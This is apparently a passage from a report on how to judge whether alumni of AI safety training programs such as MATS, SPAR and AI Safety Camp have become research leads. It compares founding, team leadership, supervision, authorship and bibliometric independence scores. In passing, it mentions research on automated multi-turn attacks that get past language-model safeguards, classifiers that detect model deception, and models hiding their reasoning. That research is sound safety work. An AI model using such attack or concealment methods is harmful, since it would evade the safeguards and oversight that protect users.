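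Hobbhahn is best placed to judge this, but he credits MATS with bringing the founders together, which is a narrower claim than saying it taught him to lead research. A funder's record of his 2022 stipend of $30,103, *Marius Hobbhahn*, also lists Apollo's founding among the outcomes. MATS and the funder may both have helped, and both could count him as a lead.

It is also unclear how many people to count. *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023) names eight starting members, one of whom, Beren Millidge, soon left. At least two of the eight, Hobbhahn and Mikita Balesni, are MATS alumni. Hobbhahn calls himself a cofounder, as does Lee Sharkey, who was in charge of research and strategy at the launch. Balesni calls himself a "founding member". Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* calls Hobbhahn "founder", so an assessor who relied on that page might not look for other founders.

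Apollo didn't clearly have a single scientific head, so a rule that counts only that person as a lead would be hard to apply there. According to *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* (2023), Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer led the work on evaluations, which test what AI models can do and tend to do, with guidance from Hobbhahn. Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun led the interpretability work with guidance from Sharkey. Since people can lead research jointly, all six might qualify.

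| Rule for crediting founders | People credited at Apollo | Confirmed MATS alumni among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every starting member | 8 | 2 |
| Those who call themselves cofounders | 2 (Hobbhahn, Sharkey) | 1 |
| The person with the title of research lead at launch | 1 (Sharkey) | 0 |
| Everyone who led or guided an area of research in 2023 | 6 | 2 |
| Starting members still at Apollo | At least 3 (Hobbhahn, Scheurer, Chris Akin) | 1 |
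| Self-described cofounders still at Apollo | 1 (Hobbhahn) | 1 |

MATS gets between zero and two leads from Apollo, depending on how a lead is defined. The rule that gives zero seems sensible, even though Apollo's chief executive thinks the organization would not exist without MATS.

Requiring founders to have stayed at their organizations is probably a mistake. Sharkey and Bushnaq have both moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, and MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* describes Sharkey as a principal investigator there whose team develops new interpretability methods. He is still a very plausible lead, but the rule would drop him for changing employers while keeping Akin, who runs operations. A minimum period of directing research, such as a year, would better exclude short-lived projects without penalizing people who move.

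The choice of rule also affects MATS's overall figures. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (August 2026) repeats the 10 percent figure and the count of more than 30 initiatives, now for 631 alumni. If the 10 percent covers all alumni, about 63 people founded those initiatives, or roughly two per initiative. Crediting one person per initiative would then roughly halve the number of founders.

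Another option is to split the credit. Each of Apollo's eight starting members would count as an eighth of a founder, and MATS would get a quarter of a founder for its two confirmed alumni. This prevents a large founding team from inflating a program's total, and the shares of programs that trained different members add up without double counting. But the total is no longer a number of people, and the head of operations gets as much credit as the head of research.

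### Founders who do not lead research

In a November 2025 LessWrong post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that AI safety gives researchers more status, pay and access than people who build organizations, which discourages potential founders. A good founder can recruit, train and place many researchers, and Kidd thought the field was short of this capacity. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50 percent a year, while the number of researchers in the field grew by only 25 percent. He acknowledged a conflict of interest as a founder himself and called the post "a lot of hot takes".

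Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the people who founded the best organizations also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems as they went. His main reason was that AI safety can't rely on market forces. A normal start-up learns from its customers whether its product is good, but an AI safety organization can attract money and staff without making anyone safer. Its founders therefore need their own understanding of the problem to notice when they are going wrong. Habryka expected that encouraging young people to found something would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to the large AI developers. He also admitted that a record of writing isn't a great predictor of success.

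Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas on other people, but need not publish original research to do so. He made an exception for research organizations, whose founders "often should be leading research papers". His examples of successful organizations included research groups such as Redwood Research and METR, but also BlueDot Impact, Constellation and MATS itself. He knew of only two companies of the kind Habryka feared that had come out of the field, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka was not surprised, because the business had only recently become very profitable.

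Neither Kidd nor Habryka offered data on which founders succeed. Whichever of them is right, an assessor counting leads needs to know what kind of organization it is and what the founder does there. If Kidd is right, founders who do no research can be very valuable, and a program should report them separately so that they get credit without being mistaken for research leads. If Habryka is right, a founder's writing and understanding are more informative than having founded an organization.

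Kidd's own career illustrates the problem. In an interview with Jacob Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he said that he was one of five participants in the MATS pilot, and that the organizers then invited him to help run the next program before moving on. MATS now calls him a co-founder of both MATS and the London Initiative for Safe AI. He could therefore count as a MATS alumnus who founded MATS. He told Haimes that his earlier research had involved less contact with people than he wanted, and that he identifies somewhat with the Amplifier type. He describes himself as a successful builder of organizations, which is different from leading research.

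Thomas Larsen, another alumnus MATS features, left a research institute to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Under the founding rule, he would count as a lead because he founded the advocacy group, and the research he has done since would not be considered.

Founders of product companies are harder to classify. One participant in the summer 2024 program co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, according to MATS. The founder of such a company might set an ambitious technical direction or spend most of the week on fundraising and sales, and would have the same title either way.

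A founder's job can also change. In late 2025 MATS described Hobbhahn as Apollo's chief executive and the leader of its evaluations team. By late 2026 Apollo was a public benefit corporation selling Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* now lists Hobbhahn under leadership and "Monitoring & Product", and names Alexander Meinke as Head of Research. Hobbhahn may still decide what Apollo studies, but the team page now gives less evidence of it than his profile did a year earlier.

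### The new track for founders

False inclusions are likely to become more common. MATS first ran a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, according to its *Autumn 2026*, and is offering it again in winter 2027. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that the program runs the track because there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to take charge of them, and more money than the field can spend.

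Participants build and launch a project with weekly advice from people who have done it before. Some projects are close to research, such as companies that turn interpretability or security work into products. Others involve headhunting, running events on the welfare of AI systems, or finding jobs for people in an investor's database of thousands of contacts. MATS accepts founders and operators without a traditional research background.

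This seems a reasonable response to the shortage of managers that employers described in 2024. But if it works, MATS's share of founders will rise even if it trains no more research leads than before, which would mislead anyone using founding as a proxy for becoming a research lead. MATS could prevent this by publishing the figure for each track.

### How many organizations are there to found?

There are also so few founders that chance matters a lot. A September 2025 count of the field found 70 technical AI safety organizations with about 645 full-time staff, and 45 organizations in areas such as governance and advocacy with about 489. Only 25 of the 70 technical organizations were founded in 2023 or 2024. Assuming two founders each, that is about 50 people in two years, including graduates of every training program in the world and founders who never attended one.

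The rule for crediting cofounders can determine how a small program ranks, though it has little effect on a larger program's rate. If a program has 31 alumni, as many as Clay found for PIBBSS, and three of them start an organization together, its rate is 10 percent when all three count as leads and 3 percent when only one does.

An assessor also can't identify leads just by looking up the founders of listed organizations. The 70 technical entries in the count include MATS and Constellation, several university groups, and a few individuals working alone. A researcher who names a one-person project has nominally founded an organization, but may be doing the same thing as another researcher who works under their own name. Requiring at least one employee who isn't a founder would remove most of these cases, but it would also remove some real leads who prefer to work alone.

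Many leads could never meet the founding rule where they work. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute accounted for 135 of the 645 technical staff, about a fifth. The first three are older than MATS, and the British government set up the fourth, so an alumnus can direct a large research program at any of them without being a founder. The true share of people in this position is probably higher, since commenters on the count pointed out that it missed many people who do safety work at organizations that don't describe themselves as doing it.

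### What does a job title reveal?

A rule based on heading a team would include Joseph Bloom at the AI Security Institute and people like Meinke, who directs research at an organization he is not credited with founding. For many other people, their job title is little help in deciding whether they qualify.

| Title | Example | What it reveals about leading research |
|---|---|---|
| CEO / Co-Founder | Hobbhahn, Apollo | Responsible for the organization, but possibly not for its daily research |
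| Head of Research | Meinke, Apollo | Very likely directs research |
| Principal Investigator | Sharkey, Goodfire | Has a research team, though the title need not involve a grant |
| Member of Technical Staff | Scheurer, Apollo; Bushnaq, Goodfire | Almost nothing |
| Member of Governance Staff | Alejandro Ortega, Apollo | Almost nothing |
| Engineering Manager (Product) | A vacancy at Apollo in 2026 | Heads a team that builds a product |

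Titles differ partly because organizations use them for different purposes. Government institutes tend to have formal grades and named units, so it is easy to identify who heads a unit. AI companies often give nearly all their technical employees the same title, including both new hires and people who set the direction for a team. In a small nonprofit, such as Jesse Hoogland's Timaeus, the executive director may also shape the research agenda.

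A job title that doesn't indicate seniority can leave it unclear whether someone leads research, as in Scheurer's case. The 2023 hiring post names him as one of two people leading Apollo's evaluations, but his current title would suit a new engineer equally well, so it doesn't show whether he leads a project now. Ortega's role is also unclear. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* records that he was about to start a six-month placement at Apollo, and Apollo's team page confirms that he now works there on governance. An assessor can tell from these pages that ERA helped him into the field, but not whether he directs anyone's research.

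Hiring announcements are often better evidence than team pages. To attract applicants, an employer has to tell them what a team does and who they would work with, so Apollo's 2023 post named the people behind each line of work. Programs' mentor pages are useful for the same reason. But both describe a person at only one moment, and only if the team was hiring or the person was mentoring. An assessor who relied on them would find more leads at growing organizations than at stable ones.

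### Managers who carry out someone else's agenda

Even a clear job title can be misleading, because managing researchers and choosing what they study are separate jobs. Suppose the director of an institute decides it should measure how well AI models can hide their reasoning. She appoints a manager, who hires four people, sets deadlines and reviews their work. A senior scientist on the team designs the experiments and decides which kinds of hiding to look for, so the manager heads the team without having chosen its problem or its approach.

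Excluding every manager with a boss would be too strict, because all researchers work within limits that somebody else has set. Even founders have to persuade funders. Whether a manager counts as a lead depends on how much choice those limits leave. If the director had asked only for research on deception, and the manager had picked hidden reasoning as the most important part of it and planned the experiments, the manager would be a lead on any reasonable reading.

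An assessor could ask whether the head of a team can stop one project and start another without a superior's approval of the new research question. This is a good test of independence but hard to apply from public records. Papers and job advertisements occasionally show whether this is the case. Otherwise the assessor has to ask the person or, preferably, both the person and a colleague, since people may exaggerate their own freedom.

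A workable rule would require that the person heads a team of at least two others, that the team's main output is research, and that a document or colleague confirms that the person helped choose the team's direction. The first two conditions would exclude Apollo's product engineering manager. The third is needed because the first two alone would mostly identify people who had been promoted.

### Which programs do well under each rule

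Counting founders as leads favors programs that bring participants together in person for long enough to find partners, which Hobbhahn valued about MATS. Kidd told Haimes that alumni also succeed at founding organizations because they leave with references from well-known researchers, which matter a great deal to funders when a founder has no track record. Programs near the main offices and funders in the San Francisco Bay Area and London should have an advantage for the same reason. Remote programs will probably do worse, even if their participants have equally good ideas.

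Counting team heads as leads favors programs that send people to large employers, which have more teams and so need more heads. Among these programs, those whose alumni join government institutes will do better than those whose alumni join companies with flat titles, unless the assessor looks beyond the title. Programs that admit experienced people also benefit, because employers may hire their alumni directly into senior posts. A 23-year-old from another program might need five years to reach the same position, which is longer than most observation windows.

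Programs that send people into PhDs do badly under both rules at first, because doctoral students seldom found organizations and almost never head teams. Some will run university groups a decade later.

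## Does supervising junior researchers make someone a lead?

Supervising junior researchers is good evidence of leading research if it lasts a year or more and the supervisor chose the problem. Most of the supervision in AI safety's public records is weaker evidence because it consists of a few months of part-time mentoring, and some programs accept mentors who only recently finished a program themselves.

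Counting people who supervise junior researchers as leads has two advantages. Employers say the field lacks supervisors, so a program that produces them is useful even if some of them don't lead research. The criterion also includes people whom a rule based on grants would miss. SPAR, a part-time remote program, listed 137 projects for spring 2026 along with the mentors' names and employers. The mentors include Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind and David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, whose employers presumably pay for their research. Each listing also describes the project the mentor proposed, which is better evidence of who chose the problem than most job titles are.

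### What universities accept

Swedish universities have to judge a researcher's independence when they appoint a docent, a rank roughly equal to associate professor in the United States. Van den Besselaar and Sandström quote the 2014 instructions of the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm. Under these instructions, applicants could show independence by having research responsibility as the supervisor of a PhD student or guest researcher.

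Karolinska has since dropped that rule. Under guidelines in force since November 2025, applicants need at least two papers as first or last author, both written after the PhD and without their doctoral supervisors (Karolinska Institutet, 2025). They must be last author on at least one. Supervision now counts as teaching, for which applicants need 30 points, with at most eight from supervising or examining theses. Being the main supervisor of a PhD student or postdoc earns two points, whether or not the work is finished.

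Supervision still matters indirectly, because the last author of a medical paper is usually the senior researcher who oversaw the work. But Karolinska Institutet also asks applicants to describe their contribution to the scientific question and study design relative to their coauthors'. This is a much closer test of who led the research than the 2014 rule was.

Other Swedish faculties disagree about whether supervision shows independence. For Stockholm University's science faculty, the *Guidelines and assessment procedure for the appointment of docent* (2026) still list at least a year as main supervisor among the signs of independence, along with starting a line of research and winning grants as main applicant. Supervision is not enough by itself there, and an outside expert reads the applicant's publications. Linköping University's *Guidelines for the admission of docents* (2023) treat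 supervision as teaching, as Karolinska does, and judge independence by papers and grants.

### Four kinds of supervision

A PhD supervisor is responsible for a line of work for years and has often designed it. Van den Besselaar and Sandström note that PhD students and postdocs generally work on projects that someone else designed, often the principal investigator who supervises them. But evidence from PhD supervision arrives very late, because an alumnus of a training program would have to get a university post, recruit a student and wait several years for the thesis. Counting students who haven't finished would shorten the wait, but the assessor would lose the evidence that the supervisor can see a project through.

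Mentoring in a training program is much shorter. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week, and its spring 2026 round ran for about 13 weeks, so a mentor could meet the criterion with as little as 26 hours of work. The mentor usually chooses the problem but doesn't have to keep working on it after the round ends.

Managing an employee tends to last longer and carries more responsibility for the person. But as with heading a team, someone else may have decided what the employee studies.

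AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which leads propose projects and recruit volunteers to work on them. Nobody assigns the leads a topic, so leading a team is fairly good evidence that the person chose the problem. It is weaker evidence of responsibility, because the lead has no staff to pay and no employer to answer to.

A minimum number of people supervised would not separate strong cases from weak ones. AI Safety Camp generally lists a project's lead first, and on that basis Valentin Slepukhin had 22 team members in 2025 and Abram Demski had four. A minimum of five would exclude Demski, although he was teaching the team his own research agenda, met each member every week and coauthored with two of them.

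### How programs choose mentors

| | MATS | SPAR | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Mentor | Mentor | Research Lead in 2024 and 2025, Project Lead in 2026 |
| Experience expected | "Leading researchers" | Similar to a late PhD student or a MATS scholar | For research projects, a year of a PhD, a completed program or an internship is enough |
| Share accepted | 27% of applicants, winter 2026 | No public figure | 67% to 80% of proposals, depending on the area, 2024 |
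| Size of a 2026 round | 100 mentors, 120 fellows | 137 projects | At least 27 projects |

MATS is the most selective of the three on the available figures. Kidd said in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* that the program accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026. The program has still kept growing, and MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that round as its largest yet.

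Even so, MATS does not choose mentors only for their independence. It also uses a measure of research diversity, so it could reject a strong applicant because enough mentors already cover the same area. Kidd also described a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, and one commenter complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on what the commenter considered the real problems of alignment. An independent theorist is now probably less likely to become a MATS mentor than an equally independent experimenter.

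Mentors don't all need to lead research. MATS's list of autumn 2026 mentors includes the chief executive of BlueDot Impact and a biosecurity researcher who recently moved into grantmaking. Both may be excellent mentors for people who want to build organizations or fund research.

SPAR sets a lower bar for mentors but considers their experience. Senior graduate students, academics and professionals can propose anything within its focus areas, while junior graduate students and MATS scholars should stay close to their existing research. For a recent MATS scholar, that could mean continuing a direction that a MATS mentor chose. SPAR also tells prospective mentors that the role will help them develop research management skills, so some are still learning to supervise.

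### "Research lead" as a title

AI Safety Camp used the title "Research Lead" for people who propose and run its projects. For the 2025 edition, it considered applicants qualified if they were at least a year into a PhD or had completed a program such as MATS, PIBBSS or an earlier camp. Their idea didn't have to be original, as long as they understood it and cited its source. Organizers helped applicants improve their proposals before judging the proposals.

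This is a reasonable way to let people try leading a project, but it sets a much lower standard than the term usually implies. In a fundraising appeal for the 2025 edition of AI Safety Camp, the organizers said they looked for thoughtful research leads who "at some point could become well-recognized researchers". They also wrote that they had rejected only a third of the 2024 proposals on restricting AI development and a fifth of the others, and wanted to be more selective.

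Counting everyone with the title "research lead" would have a large effect. AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition opened applications for 29 projects and had 159 participants, according to its post *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. If each project had one lead and the total includes them, 18 percent of participants held the title before the research began. That is nearly twice the share of MATS alumni who are founders, as reported by MATS.

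For 2026, AI Safety Camp changed the title from "Research Lead" to "Project Lead". An assessor who searched CVs for "research lead" would find people from the 2024 and 2025 editions but miss those who did the same job in 2026. The new title suits the program better, since some projects are not research. The program lists leads for a YouTube channel, a writers' circle, an outreach campaign and a drive to recruit organizers for the activist group Stop AI.

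The title wasn't used consistently even within the 2025 edition. One team working on the limits of controlling AI listed Remmelt Ellen as project lead, Anders Sandberg as research lead and Forrest Landry as supervisor. Under a rule based on titles, any one of them or all three could count as a lead.

### Programs that appoint their own alumni

If a lead is defined as someone who supervises junior researchers, a program can raise its own share of leads by appointing its alumni as mentors. Suppose two programs have each trained 100 people, and 10 of each program's alumni lead research but none supervises anyone. If the first program then makes 15 alumni mentors and the second recruits all its mentors from elsewhere, the first has a rate of 15 percent and the second has a rate of zero, even if none of the 15 mentors leads research.

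Six people who were team members at AI Safety Camp in 2025 returned as leads for 2026: Manuela García Toro, Sean Herrington, Ihor Kendiukhov, Preeti Ravindra, Evan Harris and Kuil Schoneveld. Together they run five of the camp's 27 or more projects. Under the supervision criterion, the camp gained six leads in less than a year by accepting five proposals.

Some of the six may well be research leads. Four of the five projects are on a different topic from the one the person's team studied in 2025. Kendiukhov, for example, had worked on whether language models update their beliefs according to Bayes' theorem, and then proposed comparing ways to control AI systems that their developers can't trust. The exception is Schoneveld, who took charge of Autostructures, a project on designing new interfaces for AI, after joining it as a team member the year before. A change of topic is better evidence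 of independence than the appointment, because it suggests the person chose the problem.

One remedy is to count only mentors whom another body has chosen. The MATS alum Nina Panickssery would still count, because SPAR chose her too. This is a clear improvement, but the other body's judgment isn't fully independent. SPAR uses a MATS scholar as its benchmark for experience, and AI Safety Camp accepts finishing MATS as a sufficient qualification, so an alum can become a supervisor elsewhere largely because MATS admitted them. Appointments by several bodies are more convincing. Gary Abel, who leads research at the company Fourth Eon Biosecurity, for example, has mentored people through SPAR, MATS, ERA and a Coefficient Giving program.

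Another remedy is to count only supervisors whose trainees completed some work. This excludes people who accepted the role and did little, but the test is easy to pass. SPAR requires regular written reports and ends with a demonstration day, so almost every project produces something that would count. A stricter test, such as a published paper, would exclude supervisors who took on a risky question and got no result.

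Two people who led AI Safety Camp projects in 2025 and then became SPAR mentors pass both tests:

- Shivam Raval's team studied whether simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity can detect deception. It submitted a workshop paper within about six weeks and later won computing time for further work. Raval was also an ordinary member of another team in the same edition. At SPAR, Raval proposed a project on monitoring models' written reasoning.
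- Diogo Cruz's team automated attacks that try to get past a model's safeguards over several turns of conversation, and found them more effective than single-turn attacks. Cruz's SPAR project, run jointly with Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, is about measuring whether AI agents understand their own situation. It continues earlier work that the two did with other mentees.

Cruz's record is more informative because it includes a second project on the same problem. A supervisor who was only filling a mentor slot for three months would be unlikely to continue the work with new people. An assessor could look for follow-up projects like this in the project lists that SPAR and AI Safety Camp already publish.

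Even with both remedies, the criterion favors MATS, because other programs recognize MATS as a qualification. Without the remedies, the criterion favors any program that fills many mentor places with its own alumni. It also favors recent cohorts, because the number of mentor places has grown. SPAR had 80 projects and 309 mentees in fall 2025, according to Kairos, which runs it, and 137 projects one round later. But remote mentoring gives alumni far from Berkeley and London a better chance than the founding criterion does.

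### When AI systems do the junior work

The criterion depends on research leads needing junior researchers, which is becoming less true. Most of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to take over routine experimental work, and some AI Safety Camp projects were already shifting this work to AI.

In 2025 a team led by Lovkush Agarwal tried to automate parts of AI safety research. It first studied AI Scientist, Sakana's system for carrying out research projects, and then split into three groups to automate different kinds of safety work. Another team tested language models in invented worlds with random scientific laws. The best models could form and test hypotheses about those laws, though not reliably, and models have improved a great deal since. For 2026, Konstantinos Krampis proposed using AI agents to collect and analyze thousands of diagrams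 that trace how a language model reaches its answers. This would be impractical by hand, and a few years earlier it might have been a job for a large group of students.

A researcher who directs 20 AI agents can be responsible for an ambitious line of work without supervising anyone. In 2023, she might have needed three assistants to do the same research and so met the criterion. A program could therefore train as many leads as before, but the number counted could fall. The fall would probably be largest for programs whose alumni join companies with a lot of computing power.

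Counting AI agents as junior researchers would not solve this. Anyone can start an agent without persuading another person that the project is worthwhile, and the number of agents someone runs mostly reflects their budget. Supervision is also so valuable to a field short of human supervisors because it produces more of them, which supervising agents does not do.

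## Can authorship show that a researcher has an agenda of their own?

Writing a research agenda is good evidence that someone leads research, if an assessor can tell whose ideas it contains. The author has to decide which problems matter and how to work on them, which is most of what a lead does. The criterion also works for researchers without junior staff, including those who delegate their experiments to AI agents. But many agendas have several authors, and an author list rarely shows who decided what.

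Another approach is to measure how far a researcher's work has moved away from a former supervisor's. This is promising for academics with long publication records but much less reliable for people who finished a training program two or three years ago.

### First, last and joint authors

The assessor first has to decide which publications count. A paper that reports a single experiment isn't an agenda, because an agenda guides several projects. A reasonable test is whether the text describes problems it doesn't solve and at least two later projects work on some of them. The author may have run those later projects themselves, since uptake by other people is a separate criterion.

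Author order is weak evidence that a researcher has their own agenda. A typical fellowship paper lists the fellow first for doing most of the work and the mentor last for overseeing it, but either could have thought of the question. Joint first authors have agreed that they did similar amounts of work, but one may have conceived the project and the other written most of the code. In fields that list authors alphabetically, the order doesn't show who contributed what.

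A sole author is easier to credit, but van den Besselaar and Sandström consider single authorship a poor test of independence now that hardly anyone can do research alone. They also quote a Swedish Research Council working group, which observed in 2007 that young researchers in large networks often have many publications but no prominent place in the author lists. A rule based on author position would miss any research leads among them.

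### Counting leads in a paper with 29 authors

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out what remains to be done in one branch of interpretability, including finding better ways to break a network into parts, describe what each part does and check those descriptions. It also discusses policy questions and uses such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning. At least three of its 29 authors attended training programs, Joseph Bloom and Jesse Hoogland at MATS and Alejandro Ortega at ERA.

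| Rule | People credited | Are Bloom, Hoogland and Ortega included? |
|---|---|---|
| Every author | 29 | Yes |
| First and last authors | 2 (Lee Sharkey, Tom McGrath) | No |
| Those credited with the direction in the contribution statement | 2 (Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai) | No |

Counting every author is clearly too generous. The paper carries a notice that its contents don't necessarily reflect any individual author's views, so some of the 29 may disagree with parts of the agenda. Counting them all would also treat Ortega, whose role at Apollo is unclear, the same as Bloom and Hoogland, who hold leading positions.

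The rule for first and last authors gives a plausible total but probably credits one person wrongly. After Sharkey and Chughtai, the list mostly groups authors by organization, with the organizations in roughly alphabetical order. In the September 2025 journal version, the author from METR moved ahead of the authors from MIT, which fits that pattern better than an order based on seniority. McGrath's place at the end of the original list is therefore not evidence that he oversaw the work.

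The contribution statement is better evidence. According to it, Sharkey managed the project and synthesized the material, and Chughtai worked on the framing, but the assessor still has to decide what counts as direction. If only framing counts, Chughtai alone gets credit. It seems more reasonable to assume that combining 29 people's views also involves deciding which problems matter, and to credit both. Apollo Research produced the synthesis on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a funder, so Sharkey and Chughtai may not have been entirely free to choose the task.

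A review like this also combines many people's agendas. Its compiler may know the field extremely well without leading most of the work it describes, while a contributor may lead one part of that work. Shorter agendas written by one to three people are easier to judge, because an assessor could ask each author who proposed the central question and treat the answer as reliable if they agree.

### Agendas published as forum posts

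Many AI safety agendas first appear on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. Sharkey and colleagues cite many posts from both. An assessor who relied on citation databases such as Web of Science and Scopus would miss these posts, because the databases mainly cover journals, books and conference proceedings. That would leave out a lot of work, since posts were the most common type of publication in MATS's 2024 alumni survey. It would probably affect theorists more than experimenters, because theorists can publish a complete argument as a post, while experimenters have more reason to write a conference paper. Programs that train theorists would then appear to produce fewer leads than they do.

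Searching the forums by name would solve much of this. Posts have exact dates, so the assessor can easily check whether they fall within the observation window. Some authors use pseudonyms, though, and the assessor would need the program's help to match them to alumni.

Publishing a post is also very easy, so someone can finish a program, list interesting problems under the title "My research agenda" and never work on any of them. Requiring two later projects would exclude such cases. The assessor should also avoid counting the same agenda twice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, came out as a preprint in January 2025, was announced in a separate LessWrong post and then appeared in a journal.

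### Measuring distance from a supervisor

Van den Besselaar and Sandström's method ignores author order. They take all of a researcher's papers, compare them with the former supervisor's, and calculate four measures:

- I1 is the supervisor's centrality in the researcher's coauthor network, which consists of the researcher, all of his or her coauthors and the links between people who have written together. A person is central if they are linked to others who are themselves well connected. The researcher's centrality is set at 1, so a supervisor with a value near 1 is almost as central as the researcher, which suggests dependence.
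- I2 is the supervisor's clustering in the same network. It is the share of possible pairs among the supervisor's coauthors there who have also written with each other. A high value suggests independence.
- I3 is the share of the researcher's papers that do not have the supervisor as a coauthor.
- I4 is the share of the researcher's topics on which the supervisor has not been active.

High clustering suggests independence because it means the supervisor's coauthors in the researcher's network mostly belong to one close group. Suppose a supervisor has written with the researcher and three other people in the network, and all four have written with one another. All six possible pairs are linked, so I2 is 1, and the researcher's other coauthors are outside that group. Now suppose the supervisor has written with the researcher and six others, who form three separate pairs. Only nine of the 21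 possible pairs are linked, so I2 falls to 0.43. This supervisor is involved in several parts of the researcher's network, so less of it is the researcher's own.

To find topics for I4, van den Besselaar and Sandström compare the papers' reference lists. The similarity of two papers is

similarity = shared references / √(references in the first × references in the second).

If one paper has 40 references, another has 90 and they share 12, the similarity is 12/√(40 × 90), or 0.2. An algorithm then groups similar papers into topics. The grouping includes the supervisor's papers from the decade before the researcher's PhD, so that a return to one of the supervisor's older interests doesn't automatically look like a new topic.

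The four measures are combined into one score:

independence = ((1 − I1) + I2 + I3 + 2 × I4) / 4.

For the researcher called RC, this gives

((1 − 0.04) + 0.76 + 0.83 + 2 × 0.50) / 4 = 3.55 / 4 = 0.89.

For RB, it gives

((1 − 0.91) + 0.11 + 0.04 + 2 × 0.14) / 4 = 0.52 / 4 = 0.13.

RC's supervisor has a very small role in RC's network, and half of RC's topics are new. RB's supervisor is nearly as central to RB's network as RB is, and RB has only two papers without the supervisor.

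| Researcher | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 | Score | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Full professor |
| RA | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 | Full professor |
| RD | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Industry |
| RB | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Industry |

The double weight on I4 is hard to justify. Van den Besselaar and Sandström doubled the weight because the share of own topics ranged only from 0 to 0.5, but that was the range among these four people. I4 can be as high as 1, which would let the overall score reach 1.25. Van den Besselaar's later version of the score, in *Latent variables, measurement models and bibliometric data* (2024), is a plain average. This lowers RC's score to 0.76 and RA's to 0.65, but leaves the order of the four unchanged.

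### How good is the evidence for the measure?

The 2019 study was a proof of concept with four researchers in two pairs, each pair from the same specialty. One pair worked in chemistry and the other in life science, according to *Independent researchers progress further* (2019), an article from KTH, Sandström's university. Research managers had named all four as very promising early in their careers. In each pair, the researcher with the higher independence score became a professor, although the other's work had more citation impact.

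Two pairs are far too few to show that independence helps a career. If the scores had nothing to do with careers, the future professor would still have the higher score in both pairs one time in four. KTH's headline therefore greatly overstates the evidence. Discover Magazine's *Independence a new performance indicator for researchers* made a similar criticism of the preprint and called the measures crude. It added that someone who keeps working with a former supervisor may still be opening new directions.

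The measure is also a problem to use in AI safety because the outcome it tracks is becoming a professor. That is a reasonable sign of success for someone who wanted an academic career, but a poor test of who leads research. RB, for example, left for an industrial research laboratory and may have led a team there.

Möller, van den Besselaar and Mom (2022), in *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?*, later showed that such indicators can be calculated on a much larger scale using Scopus. Their main difficulty was finding out who had supervised whom. They suggested using a researcher's most frequent coauthor during the PhD as a stand-in, since this is often the supervisor. They concluded that independence from the supervisor is a good indication of how a junior researcher's independence develops, but that a reliable measure may need to include other things, such as whether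 the researcher has set up their own laboratory.

Mom, Möller and van den Besselaar (2023), in *Determinants of cognitive mobility*, collected data on 987 people who earned doctorates at a Dutch university between 2000 and 2005, and analyzed those in medicine. They measured the share of a person's topics on which that person had not published with their supervisor during the PhD, a simpler version of I4. Researchers with a higher share in the five years after the PhD entered more new topics in the following five years, even after the analysis controlled for how much they published. The number of papers was a somewhat stronger predictor.

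This is useful evidence that a researcher's distance from their supervisor is related to what they do later. But the outcome was again a count of topics, which doesn't show who chose them. The simpler measure also treats a topic as the researcher's own if the supervisor worked on it without them.

Other evidence suggests that citations would be a bad replacement. *Research independence* (2024), a study of PhD students in France, found that more independent students were more likely to start an academic career. The more independent students who did so published more articles but received fewer citations. A rule that recognized an agenda only if its author was highly cited could therefore exclude some of the most independent people.

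### One paper without the supervisor

The European Research Council's test for Starting Grants is much simpler. For 2027, the council still accepts a publication without the PhD supervisor as evidence of potential for independence, or an important publication as main author (ERC, 2026).

Publishing a paper without a supervisor is weak evidence that a researcher has an agenda of their own. Researcher RD would easily pass a test that required only such a paper, because a quarter of RD's papers had neither of RD's two supervisors as a coauthor. But all of those papers were on topics where the supervisors were also active, so RD's I4 is zero. RB would pass too, with two papers without a supervisor out of a long list. All four researchers pass this simpler test, so it can't distinguish the most independent of them from the least.

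A more favorable interpretation of RD's record is that RD may have been combining the two supervisors' research in an original way, since the supervisors never wrote a paper together and RD worked on a topic of each. Van den Besselaar and Sandström checked the dates and found that the supervisors had begun publishing on both topics years before RD did, which they took as a sign of dependence. But the dates don't show who thought of connecting the topics. To find that out, an assessor would have to read the papers or ask RD.

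The simpler test is also easy to game, because a supervisor who knows the rule can leave their name off one paper even if they planned the study. Under the current wording, many applicants don't need their supervisor to do this, because being main author of an important paper is enough and the supervisor can still be a coauthor.

The full indicator is harder to manipulate. Removing the supervisor's name from a paper raises I3 and may lower I1, but it doesn't change I4 if the paper still belongs to one of the supervisor's topics. To change I4 as well, the researcher would have to cite different literature, which reviewers might notice.

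In his 2024 slides, van den Besselaar questions whether the ERC's test is valid. He argues that independence can't be observed directly and must be inferred from several signs, much as a survey can't establish someone's politics just by asking how they voted last time. This is a good objection to using the test as a measure, but the ERC offers the paper as an example of early promise, not as proof of independence, and its panels also assess the proposal and the applicant's record.

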